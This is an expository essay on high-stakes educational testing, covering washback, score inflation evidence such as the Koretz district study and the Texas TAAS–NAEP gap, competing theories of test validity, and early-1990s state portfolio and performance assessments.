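Unlike a quiz in a psychology experiment, a state test may determine whether a pupil moves up a grade, whether a principal gets a bonus, and how a school compares with its neighbours in the local newspaper. Educators call such tests "high-stakes", and a test's effect on the teaching and learning that come before it "washback". Under pressure to raise scores, many teachers spend more time on what the test covers and copy its question style in class. Scores usually go up, but when researchers give the same pupils an unfamiliar test of the same subject, much of the gain can disappear, sometimes even if the second test is also multiple choice.

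### Cheap tests and the naval gunners

Frederiksen argued in *The Real Test Bias* that tests bias what schools teach, and that this is more serious than what people usually mean by test bias, which is unfairness to some group of pupils. Officials who want to hold schools accountable usually choose multiple-choice tests because they are cheap, and in his view these had almost driven out tests that require written answers. Teaching a skill that the test leaves out doesn't raise scores, so teachers have a reason to drop it.

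Frederiksen thought conventional tests encouraged teachers to teach "crystallized intelligence" (the knowledge and skills a person has already built up) and discouraged teaching that might develop "fluid intelligence" (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). He also suggested that schools might justify more expensive tests by using them in lessons for practice and feedback.

In the 1984 version of the article, Frederiksen illustrated the argument with his work for the US Navy during the Second World War. At a school for gunner's mates, who maintain and repair naval guns, reading tests predicted trainees' grades better than tests of mechanical knowledge did. This was because instructors taught by lecture and demonstration, then set multiple-choice tests on the lectures and manuals. Frederiksen and his colleagues introduced tests in which trainees had to work on actual guns. At first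 the trainees did badly and the instructors complained. But without being told to teach differently, the instructors soon moved the classroom furniture out and the guns in, and let the trainees practise. Scores rose, and mechanical tests became better predictors of grades than reading tests.

The story is good evidence that a new test can change teaching without any other reform, though there was no comparison school. It is weaker evidence about format, because the new test also changed the content by having trainees repair guns instead of answering questions about them.

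### Teaching to the test on purpose

The testing researcher James Popham agreed that teachers would teach to important tests, and he thought schools should take advantage of it. A high-stakes test would show teachers exactly which skills mattered, and they would spend more time on them. He called this measurement-driven instruction, and in 1987 he described it as the most cost-effective way to improve public education. The gunners' school supports his view as much as Frederiksen's, since the instructors there taught to the new test and the trainees learned to repair guns.

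Shepard (1991) reports in *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?* that critics replied that measurement-driven instruction fragments, narrows and trivializes the curriculum. She adds that both sides were then arguing from theory and limited observation.

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a more general objection in the 1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell applied this to schools. He thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the scores became the goal.

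Popham and Campbell disagree about whether anyone can write a test on which learning the subject is the easiest way to get a better score. The answer depends partly on what teachers do to raise scores.

### Three ways to raise a score

Daniel Koretz, an education researcher who has studied high-stakes tests since the 1980s, distinguishes several ways teachers respond to them. Three are especially useful here. Suppose a third-grade mathematics test always includes some questions on fractions.

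Koretz counts extra time, harder work and better teaching as responses that produce real gains. For example, a teacher might notice that her pupils don't understand fractions and stay after school to have them fold and cut strips of paper until they do. These pupils will do better on any reasonable test of fractions.

A second teacher moves class time from geometry to fractions because the test has few questions on shapes. This shift is called reallocation. His pupils do know more about fractions, but their scores now exaggerate how much mathematics they know. Suppose a year of mathematics covers ten equally important topics, and the test covers five of them. If reallocation raises pupils' results by 10 points on the tested topics and lowers them by 6 on the others, their test score rises by 10 points, but their average across all ten topics rises by only 2.

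The third teacher has noticed that the fractions question always involves circling one third of three objects, so he tells his pupils to circle one. This coaches them on an incidental feature of the test and teaches them nothing about fractions.

The third case is close to a real one. In *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (2003), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shepard describes a third-grade test that showed three ice cream cones and told pupils to circle one third of them. The district's practice materials did the same with three umbrellas. She writes that many pupils who have practised only this version can't necessarily circle two thirds of three cones, let alone two thirds of nine popsicle sticks. She gives no figures for that example, but she does for an experiment by Marilyn Koczor, in which pupils learned to translate either Roman numerals into Arabic ones or Arabic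 into Roman. Koczor then tested a random half of each group in the direction they had practised and the other half in reverse. Those tested in reverse scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

Some drop is expected, since writing 14 as XIV is a slightly different skill from reading XIV as 14. But a parent told that a child has mastered Roman numerals would assume the child could do both. Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the ability people take them to represent. Coaching produces it directly, and reallocation produces it when the neglected topics are part of that ability.

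### What observers saw in classrooms

Much of the evidence on washback comes from teacher surveys and classroom observations. In a survey that Shepard reports, 68% of teachers in high-stakes districts said that they prepared pupils for tests regularly throughout the school year. Over 18 months of observations, Rottenberg and Smith found that elementary teachers had replaced real books, writing and long-term projects with word recognition, arithmetic, and exercises in spotting spelling and punctuation errors.

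Teachers also adopted the multiple-choice format. Linda Darling-Hammond and Arthur Wise, cited in Shepard's 2003 essay, found that teachers had stopped setting essay tests so their quizzes would look more like the standardised test. Pupils practised finding mistakes instead of writing, and learned to guess by crossing out wrong options. Some of the best teachers resisted by keeping what Linda McNeil called double-entry books, teaching one version of a topic for the test and another for understanding. In other classes, test preparation ran from September to March, and the real curriculum, such as Shakespeare in eighth-grade English, began only after the test.

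Teachers who dislike a test may exaggerate its effects, and researchers tend to study schools where something has changed. In *High-Stakes Testing and Curricular Control*, Au (2007) tried to get a broader picture by coding the findings of 49 qualitative US studies. A single study could show changes in both directions.

| What changed | Direction | Studies out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Narrower | 34 |
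| Content | Broader | 14 |
| How teachers organised knowledge | More fragmented | 24 |
| How teachers organised knowledge | More integrated | 10 |
| Teaching method | More lecturing and direct instruction | 32 |
| Teaching method | More pupil-led activity | 6 |

Of the 49 studies, 28 reported changes in content, in how knowledge was structured and in teaching. In 21 of those 28, the content became narrower, the knowledge more fragmented and the teaching more teacher-centred. Another six reported the opposite on all three. Two of the 49 studies found no change in the curriculum.

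Au's counts don't measure the share of classrooms that changed, because he counted studies, and he acknowledges that most of them were designed to look for changes. He also couldn't tell whether the changes lasted all year or only for the weeks before the test. Most of the cases he counted as broader content were additions of literacy skills or test-specific content. For example, some social studies teachers added reading and writing lessons because the state tested literacy. A historian would see some of these cases as narrowing.

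The six favourable studies still suggest that test design makes a difference. New York's history exam included an essay based on documents as well as multiple-choice questions. Preparing pupils for the essay meant teaching them to read and compare sources, which history teachers would want to do anyway. But a written exam doesn't guarantee good lessons. George Hillocks studied writing tests in five states and found that the poorly designed ones encouraged a mechanical five-paragraph essay. A Massachusetts teacher in another of the studies compared the result to "paint-by-numbers".

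Phelps (2011) reviewed 244 qualitative studies going back to the early 20th century and reports that 93% found testing to have a positive effect on achievement. This is compatible with Au's findings because the two reviews measured different things. A class could spend more time on direct instruction in reading and less on science, and learn to read better. The 93% figure also doesn't show how large the real gains were. If a study judges achievement by the test that teachers were preparing for, or by teachers' impressions of their pupils' scores, it may count score inflation as learning.

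Most of these studies are American, but one of the best-known studies of washback comes from Sri Lanka. Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall followed the introduction of a new national English exam, which officials hoped would support new textbooks and more practical language teaching. Observers visited classrooms over about two years. The exam changed what teachers taught and how they wrote their own tests, but it had little effect on how they taught. Many teachers had not had enough training in the new approach to adopt it, whereas the Navy's instructors already knew how to repair a gun. A test can give teachers a reason to change their methods, but they also need to know how to use the new ones.

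### The district that changed its test

In 1987 John Cannell, a West Virginia doctor, reported that almost every US state claimed to be above the national average. These claims could all have been true, because test publishers compared pupils with a "norm group" that had taken the test years before, and every state could have improved since then. But Linn, Graue and Sanders found in 1990 that scores on state and district tests were rising faster than scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for teachers or pupils.

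Researchers can check for inflated scores with an audit test, a second test of the same ability that nobody has prepared for. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) did this in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, with third graders in a large, poor urban district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, until 1986, and then switched to another, Test B. Scores on both tests are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means a pupil does as well as the average pupil in the seventh month of third grade, when the district tested.

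In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, the test's final year. It scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987 and 4.3 by 1990. In 1990, the researchers also gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83, or 3.7 after an adjustment for Test B's more recent norm group. With that adjustment, the retest showed none of the six-month gain on Test B since 1987, which newspaper readers would have taken as a sign that the schools had improved.

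Koretz and colleagues also compared the scores of individual pupils who took the district's test and one of three others.

| Second test | What was different | Mathematics score compared with the district's test |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | The particular questions | 1 month lower |
| Test C | A different test, also multiple choice | 7 months lower |
| Alternate Test B | The format, with the same intended content | 7 months lower |

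The result for the parallel form rules out leaks by teachers and a lack of effort on a test that didn't count as explanations, since either should have lowered scores on that form too. (Having just taken a similar test may have helped the pupils a little and hidden a small drop.) What the pupils had learned seems to have carried over to new questions, as long as the questions looked like those on Test B.

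Alternate Test B included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. Pupils might find these harder regardless of how they had been taught. The researchers therefore gave both tests in a low-stakes district and in a high-stakes district that used a different test, and worked out which scores on the two tests corresponded. The seven-month gap was calculated after this adjustment, so the difficulty of the new format can't easily explain it.

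The comparison with Test C is less secure because it depends on the two publishers' norm groups being equally good at mathematics. If Test B's group was weaker, the district's pupils would look better on Test B without any coaching. The reading results make a general difference in ability between the norm groups less likely, since pupils' grade equivalents in reading were about the same on both tests. The median school had gained only one month in reading on Test B since 1987, so there was little recent gain to be inflated. Reading scores on the alternate test were three months lower.

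In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps complains that the evidence for score inflation is thin and that this study used unidentified tests in an unidentified district. This is a real weakness, because nobody outside the project can check how well the tests matched. Koretz and colleagues explain that they had to promise confidentiality, and that another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political risk of being recognised. They present the findings as preliminary and limited to one grade in one district.

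### Why the correlation stays high

Coaching that raises every pupil's multiple-choice score equally leaves the correlation with a written test unchanged, as in the earlier example of the school that drilled multiple-choice questions for a term. A high correlation between the two tests is therefore not enough reason for a district to go without an audit test.

Suppose two mathematics tests cover the same content, one in multiple-choice format and one written, and their scores correlate at 0.80. Teachers spend a year drilling the multiple-choice format. Every pupil gains 0.5 standard deviations on the multiple-choice test and 0.1 on the written test, which serves as the audit. The average pupil moves from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 69th on the multiple-choice test and the 54th on the written test. The correlation is still exactly 0.80 because all pupils gained equally,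 but four fifths of the multiple-choice gain (0.4 of 0.5 standard deviations) is specific to that format.

Shepard's 2003 essay compares this to height and weight. The two correlate highly, but measuring a person's height doesn't show whether their diet is working.

In practice some schools will coach more than others, and this does lower the correlation. Among individual pupils, however, the effect is easy to miss. If the original scores have a standard deviation of σ, and the effect of coaching varies from school to school with a standard deviation of *s* and is unrelated to achievement, then

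new correlation = old correlation × σ / √(σ² + *s*²)

For individual pupils, σ is 1. With *s* at 0.3, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.77, which few people would notice. School averages vary much less than pupils' scores do. If σ for school averages is 0.3, the same coaching reduces a correlation of 0.80 between them to 0.57. If the schools with the weakest pupils coach the most, coaching can cancel out the differences between schools, and the correlation may fall to zero.

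### The Texas miracle

Something like this may have happened in Texas in the 1990s. The state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), was mainly multiple choice. Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results counted in teachers' and principals' evaluations. Texas published the questions every year, and the next year's test looked much the same. Scores rose so fast that people called it a miracle.

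*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the Texas state test with gains on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, similar to the national rise. The gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

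Some of Texas's improvement was real. Its fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, considerably more than in the rest of the country but much less than on the state test over a similar period. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* points out that another team at the RAND Corporation, where Klein worked, had celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP shortly before. The two teams' findings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because pupils can make real progress while their state's test exaggerates it.

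NAEP differs from the Texas test in its content, its mix of formats and its stakes, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap. A smaller study by the same researchers is more helpful. About 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the state tests and, a few weeks later, three tests without consequences: a multiple-choice science test, a mathematics test with written answers, and a science test in which pupils carried out experiments.

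| Pair of tests | Correlation among pupils | Correlation among school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Multiple-choice science and written mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and written mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and multiple-choice science | 0.48 | −0.07 |

Schools that did well on one low-stakes test tended to do well on the others, even though the tests used three formats. Schools' results on the state mathematics test didn't match their results on any of the low-stakes tests, including the one in the same format. For individual pupils, the state test's results looked fairly normal, as we would expect from the arithmetic above.

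Uneven coaching is a plausible explanation, especially since Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers in low-performing schools reported more test preparation than others did. But they did not measure preparation in these 20 schools, which they had not chosen to represent the state. They also found signs that the state test was too easy for some pupils, which would shrink the differences between the stronger schools' averages. Chance is less convincing, because even with only 20 schools, a true correlation of 0.45 would produce an observed correlation of 0.02 or lower only about 3% of the time, and a true correlation of 0.78 almost never would.

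### Is the format to blame?

A multiple-choice test with high stakes and similar questions every year could inflate scores because of its format, its stakes or its predictability. Most studies of washback observe all three together. The teachers in Au's 49 studies, for example, were responding to particular state tests with particular consequences, so his counts don't show what they would have done with a written test, or with a multiple-choice test that changed every year.

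The 1991 study comes closest to separating format from predictability. Mathematics scores fell by about seven months when the researchers switched to a different multiple-choice test, and by about the same amount when they used an alternate test with the same content in a different format. The gains could therefore disappear without a change of format. Pupils had apparently prepared for Test B's particular topics and the way it presented them, not just for multiple choice in general. The fall on the alternate test suggests that format can matter as well, though that test inevitably differed from Test B in wording and layout too.

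Koczor's experiment shows that stakes aren't necessary for narrow learning either. Her pupils had no bonus or school ranking at stake, but they still did badly when the question ran the other way, because they had practised only one direction. Stakes probably give teachers a reason to organise practice that narrowly. None of these studies randomly assigned schools to high or low stakes, to multiple-choice or written tests, and to predictable or varied questions, and then gave them all the same audit test. Without such an experiment, estimates of the size of each effect are largely guesswork.

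The format of a test does affect what narrow practice looks like. Pupils preparing for multiple choice learn to eliminate options and spot errors. Pupils preparing for a predictable essay question still write, which is presumably better for their writing, but they can learn tricks too. Shepard mentions the advice to add paragraph breaks anywhere, since scorers read too fast to notice whether the breaks make sense. Kentucky later saw inflated gains on a state assessment that relied heavily on written answers. Frederiksen was right that schools tend to drop what a test leaves out, but replacing multiple choice with written questions will not prevent inflated scores if teachers can guess the questions.

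## Should a test be judged by its effects on teaching?

Suppose a state introduces a multiple-choice writing test, in which pupils choose the clearest of four sentences or the best place for a paragraph break. In a trial, the scores closely match the same pupils' marks on a set of essays, so the state seems to have an accurate and cheap measure of writing. It publishes every school's results. Five years later, most schools have stopped assigning essays, and their pupils practise choosing sentences instead.

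Nearly everyone would call this a bad result. Testing researchers disagree about whether it makes the test less valid or whether the state has misused an accurate test. Some of the disagreement is only about what "validity" should cover. But testing programmes have to support their validity claims with evidence, so the definition also affects who has to check whether pupils still write essays.

### Messick's unified view

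Testers in the 1950s had three models of validity, according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* (2011). They could ask whether a test covered the right content, predicted another result, such as college grades, or reflected the trait or ability it was meant to measure. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, objected in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that this view treated the three as substitutes for one another and ignored what happens when people act on scores.

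Messick came to see validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. In *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), he treated whether a measure was adequate as a scientific question and whether its use was appropriate as an ethical one. By *Meaning and Values in Test Validation* (1988), he wanted a single concept of validity to cover both.

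His best-known statement is a chapter in the 1989 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*. Its four-cell table is based on a distinction he drew earlier in *Evidence and Ethics in the Evaluation of Tests* (1981). People interpret scores and use them, and both the interpretation and the use should be judged by evidence and by consequences. For the state's writing test, the cells would hold questions like these.

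| | Interpreting the score | Using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Does the score reflect writing ability? | Is the score relevant and useful for judging schools? |
| Consequences | What values does the label "writing" carry? | What happens to pupils and teachers when the state publishes the scores? |

The question about values is the least obvious. If the state calls the result a writing score, it implies that choosing well between sentences is most of what matters in writing. Calling it a proofreading score would imply less, and a principal might respond differently.

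Messick saw the bottom row as part of construct validity, though other writers often call it "consequential validity", as if it were a separate kind. He counted a harmful consequence against a test only when it arose because the test left out part of the construct or measured something outside it. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidelines on testing, gives an example from hiring. If an employer uses a sophisticated reading test for a job that needs only basic literacy, and one group of applicants gets fewer jobs as a result, the harm comes from testing for reading skill the job doesn't need. If the groups differ in skills the job does need, unequal hiring rates alone don't show that the test is invalid.

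By this rule, if schools dropped essays because the writing test leaves out composing, that loss counts against the test. If the state instead tested only reading and mathematics, and schools cut history to make time, the mathematics score would still reflect mathematics, so the harm to history would be a problem with the state's policy rather than the test.

One difficulty with the rule is that its verdict depends on how the test's developer describes the construct. If the developer renames the test "knowledge of written English", the test no longer omits any of its construct, and the loss of essays from teaching stops counting against its validity. Messick's supporters can reply that the developer doesn't control how scores are interpreted, and that if principals and newspapers treat them as writing scores, somebody has to defend that interpretation.

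### A test that schools can safely teach to

In *A systems approach to educational testing* (1989), John Frederiksen and Allan Collins require a good test to be "systemically valid", meaning that it leads schools to change their curriculum and teaching, and students to change how they learn, in ways that develop the skills it is supposed to measure. (This is a different Frederiksen from the one who wrote about naval gunners.) The state's writing test fails this requirement, however well its scores matched essay marks in the trial.

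Frederiksen and Collins argue that a test's validity becomes a problem when a school system adapts to the test used to measure its results. The state's trial took place before teachers had a reason to drill pupils in choosing sentences, so it can't show whether scores will keep matching essay marks.

They proposed four conditions for designing a systemically valid test:

- Directness. Pupils do the thing that the test is about, so a writing test has them write. Practice for the test is then practice in writing.
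- Scope. The tasks cover the whole range of the skill. If the test only ever asks for stories, teachers have a reason to neglect arguments and reports.
- Reliability. Different scorers, with training, give the same piece of work about the same mark.
- Transparency. Teachers and pupils understand the scoring criteria well enough to apply them to their own work.

The last condition departs from the usual secrecy of testing. A multiple-choice test loses much of its value if pupils see the answer key beforehand, but pupils who know that readers look for a clear claim backed by evidence can use that knowledge to write a better essay. Frederiksen and Collins therefore wanted testers to provide a library of scored examples and to train teachers and pupils to score. Pupils would also get feedback and chances to retake the test.

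Directness alone would not be enough, as the mechanical five-paragraph essays in some states suggest. Scope should help, because no one formula fits a story, a report and a letter of complaint. But wide scope takes many tasks, and so does a dependable score for each pupil, which makes the scheme expensive. (Several American states tried something like it in the 1990s.)

Another objection is that systemic validity depends on the schools as well as on the test. The new English exam in Sri Lanka did little to change teaching methods, in part because many teachers hadn't had enough training. The same exam might have worked well in a country with better-prepared teachers, and it seems odd to say that it would be more valid there. Frederiksen and Collins could answer that they were judging a whole testing system, of which the exam is only one part. That is reasonable, but it means that a trial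 of the questions alone can't establish systemic validity.

### The dispute of 1997

In 1997 the journal *Educational Measurement: Issues and Practice* published opposing articles on whether a test's consequences are part of its validity. Lorrie Shepard and Robert Linn argued that they are, and James Popham and William Mehrens disagreed. All four thought testers should care about consequences.

Popham wanted to keep "validity" for the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. Suppose two districts give the same mathematics test to similar pupils. One uses the results to arrange extra lessons, and the other uses them to humiliate the weakest pupils. A score of 40% is equally good evidence of what a pupil knows in either district. Calling the test less valid in the second district would hide the real problem, which is how that district treats its pupils. Popham also worried that the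 broader definition would confuse teachers and officials, many of whom still thought of validity as a property of the test itself. He had promoted tests as a way to change teaching, but a person can want a test to have good effects without counting those effects as part of its validity.

Mehrens, too, wanted to separate the accuracy of a measurement from the wisdom of the action that follows. A doctor can diagnose an illness correctly and then prescribe the wrong drug. If the patient gets worse, a single verdict on both the diagnosis and the prescription would make it harder for the hospital to find out which was wrong.

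Shepard answered that schools adopt tests for a purpose, which usually includes a claim about effects. *Validity* gives the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and keeps out those with low scores. If the scores predict which children will manage kindergarten tasks, that supports interpreting them as a measure of readiness, but it doesn't show that keeping low scorers out is good for them. They might be the children who would gain most from going. If the district claims that screening benefits children, it needs evidence about what happens to those it turns away. Shepard (2016) returned to the subject in *Evaluating test validity*, starting from the definition in the Standards, which ties the interpretation of scores to their proposed uses.

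Linn's argument was more practical. Testing programmes know they have to produce evidence of validity. If the profession stops counting consequences as part of validity, officials may treat studying them as optional, and optional research tends to lose funding when money is short. This prediction about institutions could be wrong. A broad definition doesn't guarantee funding for the research either, and state officials who don't want to know what happened to essay writing can ignore the question under either definition.

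The dispute has continued. In a later book, Gregory Cizek, a professor of educational measurement, separates validating what scores are supposed to mean from justifying what people plan to do with them. Scott Marion, who with Suzanne Lane wrote the validity chapter in NCME's 2026 handbook, acknowledged in the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) that he and Cizek had disagreed over the years, particularly about consequences.

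### Kane's chain of claims

Michael Kane offered a way to make progress without first settling the definition. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he proposed that testers write down the argument that leads from pupils' answers to the conclusion or decision, and then check how plausible it is. The evidence they need depends on the inferences and assumptions in that particular argument. For the state's writing test, it might run as follows:

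- The answer key gives credit for the better sentence.
- Pupils would get about the same score on another set of similar questions.
- Pupils with higher scores write better essays.
- Publishing the scores leads schools to teach writing better.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Editors can check the answer key, and a reliability study can support the claim about other questions. Comparing scores with essay marks tests the third claim, and testing the fourth requires finding out what teachers do. In the example, the trial supported the third claim, and the state assumed the fourth.

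The best argument for Kane's approach is that it makes validation manageable. Under Messick's broad definition, a tester could collect evidence forever. With a list of claims, the tester can start with the most doubtful one. Strong evidence for one claim also can't make up for missing evidence on another. For example, a correlation of 0.95 with essay marks doesn't support the claim about teaching.

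The approach also gives states a reason to claim less, for better or worse, because a state that claims only to measure proofreading needs much less evidence than one that claims to improve writing. A state could leave the claim about improving writing out of its documents while its governor makes that claim in speeches. Kane answers that the argument has to include the claims on which the test's actual use depends, and he thought that people should judge a decision rule by its consequences.

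### Borsboom's narrower definition

The psychologist Denny Borsboom, with Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, proposed a much simpler definition of validity in 2004. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because heat makes the mercury expand, and it would still be valid if a hospital ignored the fevers it showed.

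They argue that definitions like Messick's confuse whether something is true with how good the evidence for it is. Thermometers measured temperature before anyone had a good theory of heat. If validity depended on evidence, the thermometer would have become more valid as physics improved, even though the instrument had not changed. On their view, researchers can be wrong about a test's validity just as they can be wrong about anything else.

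Their definition leaves out effects on teaching, but it's stricter than Popham's in that a correlation isn't enough. The number of books in a home may predict how well a child reads, but counting books doesn't measure reading. The state's test might predict essay marks for a similar reason. Perhaps pupils who read a lot become good at both choosing sentences and writing them, while their ability to compose an essay has little influence on their test answers. The correlation with essay marks could then disappear as soon as schools changed their lessons, and no one could tell this from the trial. A tester who followed Borsboom would want to know how pupils arrive at their answers.

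The definition is harder to apply to writing than to temperature. "Writing ability" may be a convenient name for many different skills rather than one thing that could cause the scores. The definition also doesn't help the state decide whether to use the test.

### Where the disagreement is about words

If choosing sentences depends on having written a lot, the state's scores may have fallen over the five years along with pupils' writing, and they would still be accurate. Or test practice may have kept the scores up while the writing got worse, so that a score that used to go with a B essay now goes with a C.

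| Position | Writing gets worse and scores fall | Writing gets worse but scores hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Messick | Counts against validity if the lack of composing in the test caused it | Counts against validity |
| Frederiksen and Collins | Not systemically valid | Not systemically valid |
| Popham and Mehrens | Valid, but with a harmful effect | Conclusions about writing are no longer valid |
| Shepard and Linn | Not valid for a state that uses the test to improve writing | Not valid |
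| Kane | The claim about better teaching fails | The claims about essays and better teaching both fail |
| Borsboom | Valid if writing ability still causes the differences in scores | Doubtful, because practice now also affects scores |

People who would judge a test by its effects on teaching and people who would not mostly agree about cases where scores stay high while students learn less, because the scores have become misleading. Research on score inflation suggests that such cases are common when scores carry consequences, so in practice the two sides may often reach the same verdict on a test.

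When the scores fall too, much of the disagreement is about terminology. If a report showed that the number of essays per year had dropped from twelve to two, Popham and Linn could both advise the state to add an essay to the test, though Linn would call the finding evidence about validity and Popham would call it evidence about consequences. Cizek's division of the work also leads to much the same studies as Shepard's definition, as long as somebody does both halves.

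The definition matters more before the state buys the test. If validity includes effects on teaching, the state can require the company selling the test to provide evidence of them. If it doesn't, the company only has to show that its scores match essay marks. It would have a fair excuse for stopping there, since it knows about test questions and has no control over what principals do with the results. Nobody can observe a new test's effects before schools use it, so the company could at most describe what happened with similar tests elsewhere and suggest ways to watch for problems.

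### What the current Standards require

The Standards come from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and NCME. The newest edition listed on the official website is from 2014. According to AERA's briefing slides, *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, that edition left the treatment of validity largely unchanged but clarified the role of consequences.

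*Validity* takes a position close to Messick's. It defines validity in terms of the interpretation of scores for proposed uses, and gives narrowing of the curriculum as an example of a consequence that doesn't by itself make an interpretation less valid. Such a consequence affects validity if someone can trace it to the test leaving out part of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation) or including something irrelevant. Other consequences can still be a good reason not to use the test.

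The chapter also makes the test developer responsible for stating what the scores mean and supporting that interpretation with evidence. Someone who uses the scores in a new way has to justify the new use. *Social Consequences of Educational Measures* (Smolkowski) makes the same point. Anyone who recommends a test because it will improve teaching has to explain why, provide evidence, and give due weight to evidence against the claim (Standard 1.6). When a test has unintended consequences, someone should try to find out whether they come from what the test omits or wrongly includes (Standard 1.25). The chapter makes the people who decide to use the test responsible for ensuring this happens.

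For the writing test, the company would therefore have to show that the scores reflect writing ability and warn against likely interpretations that the evidence doesn't support. The state would have to investigate why its schools stopped assigning essays. It could compare them with schools in a similar state that publishes results just as prominently but includes an essay in its test. If those schools still assign essays, the lack of an essay in the first state's test is a likely cause. If they have stopped too, the state should look for another explanation, such as the time teachers spend marking essays.

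This division seems sensible, since the state chose to publish the results and has access to its own schools. Its weakness is that the officials who introduced the test have the least to gain from finding that it did harm. The work is also difficult. The accountability chapter in NCME's handbook describes "a considerable burden" on people looking for validity evidence, because accountability systems involve many scores and many people, from the pupil to the federal government.

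The three associations are now revising the 2014 edition. They invited comments on it until August 2023 and named the revision committee in June 2024. At AERA's 2026 meeting, AERA and NCME held a session on major changes proposed for the chapters on applications, which include educational testing and the use of tests for accountability. Laura Hamilton, one of the researchers in the Texas study, was among those listed for the session. In September 2026, NCME's *Testing Standards* page listed no edition later than 2014, and in October the front page of APA's portal for public comments listed no draft of the new Standards.

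## What happened when states adopted performance tasks and portfolios?

Around 1990, several American states tried to build tests that teachers could teach to without doing harm. Reformers reasoned that schools would teach whatever the state tested, so the state should test writing by having pupils write and science by having them experiment. Lauren and Daniel Resnick reduced the argument to three rules, which Shepard repeats in her 1991 paper: you get what you assess, you don't get what you don't assess, and you should build tests that you want educators to teach to. A 1992 commentary in Education Week compared this to sport, where a coach who prepares a team for a game is teaching to the test and nobody minds, because the game is what the players are supposed to be good at.

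Four states went especially far.

| State | What pupils did | What depended on the scores | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont, statewide from 1991–92 | Collected a year's work in mathematics and writing | Public reports, but no rewards or penalties | Smaller role by 2000 |
| Kentucky, early 1990s to 1998 | Written answers, group tasks and portfolios | Cash for schools that improved, intervention in those that didn't | Redesigned in 1998–99 |
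| California, 1993–94 | Essays and open-ended mathematics | Published school scores | Vetoed in 1994 |
| Maryland, 1991–2002 | A week of linked written tasks, some begun in groups | Published school scores and a threat of state takeover | Replaced after 2002 |

Teachers in these programmes generally said they had changed their lessons as the reformers wanted. The scores were a bigger problem. Within about a decade, most of what made the tests unusual had disappeared.

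### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont had no regular statewide test when its education department began planning one in 1988. According to *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994), officials wanted a test that would avoid the distortions testing had caused in other states and leave room for local invention, but also hold all pupils to a common standard and allow reasonable comparisons between schools. Koretz had told them in 1988 that some of these goals called for different designs.

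The programme covered grades 4 and 8. In mathematics, pupils and teachers chose five to seven "best pieces" from the year's work. Volunteer teachers scored a sample of these sets at a central location, giving each piece a mark from 1 to 4 on seven criteria, such as the pupil's approach to the problem and use of mathematical language. A fourth-grader's writing portfolio held a best piece, a letter explaining the choice, a poem or story, a personal response to something such as a book or current issue, and prose from another subject. Pupils also took a Uniform Test, which gave the state a common measure to compare with the portfolios.

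In December 1992, Rothman (1992) reported the first findings from RAND, which the state had invited to evaluate the programme. Raters agreed so little that Koretz called the scores essentially meaningless. The next table shows the correlations between two raters' scores in the first two years.

| What the raters scored | Grade 4, 1992 | Grade 4, 1993 | Grade 8, 1992 | Grade 8, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
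| Mathematics, one piece on one criterion | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, all pieces on one criterion | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics, total score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, total score | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

If scores are roughly normally distributed, two raters whose scores correlate at 0.63 will put about 28% of pupils on opposite sides of the median, compared with 50% if they scored at random. At a correlation of 0.79, the figure is still 21%.

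Vermont's raters agreed less than the ones who scored California's hands-on science stations, where two raters' marks for a single task correlated at about 0.84. Scoring was probably harder in Vermont, because raters there had to apply one general rubric to pieces that different teachers had assigned and different pupils had chosen, whereas every pupil in California had tested the same lake water.

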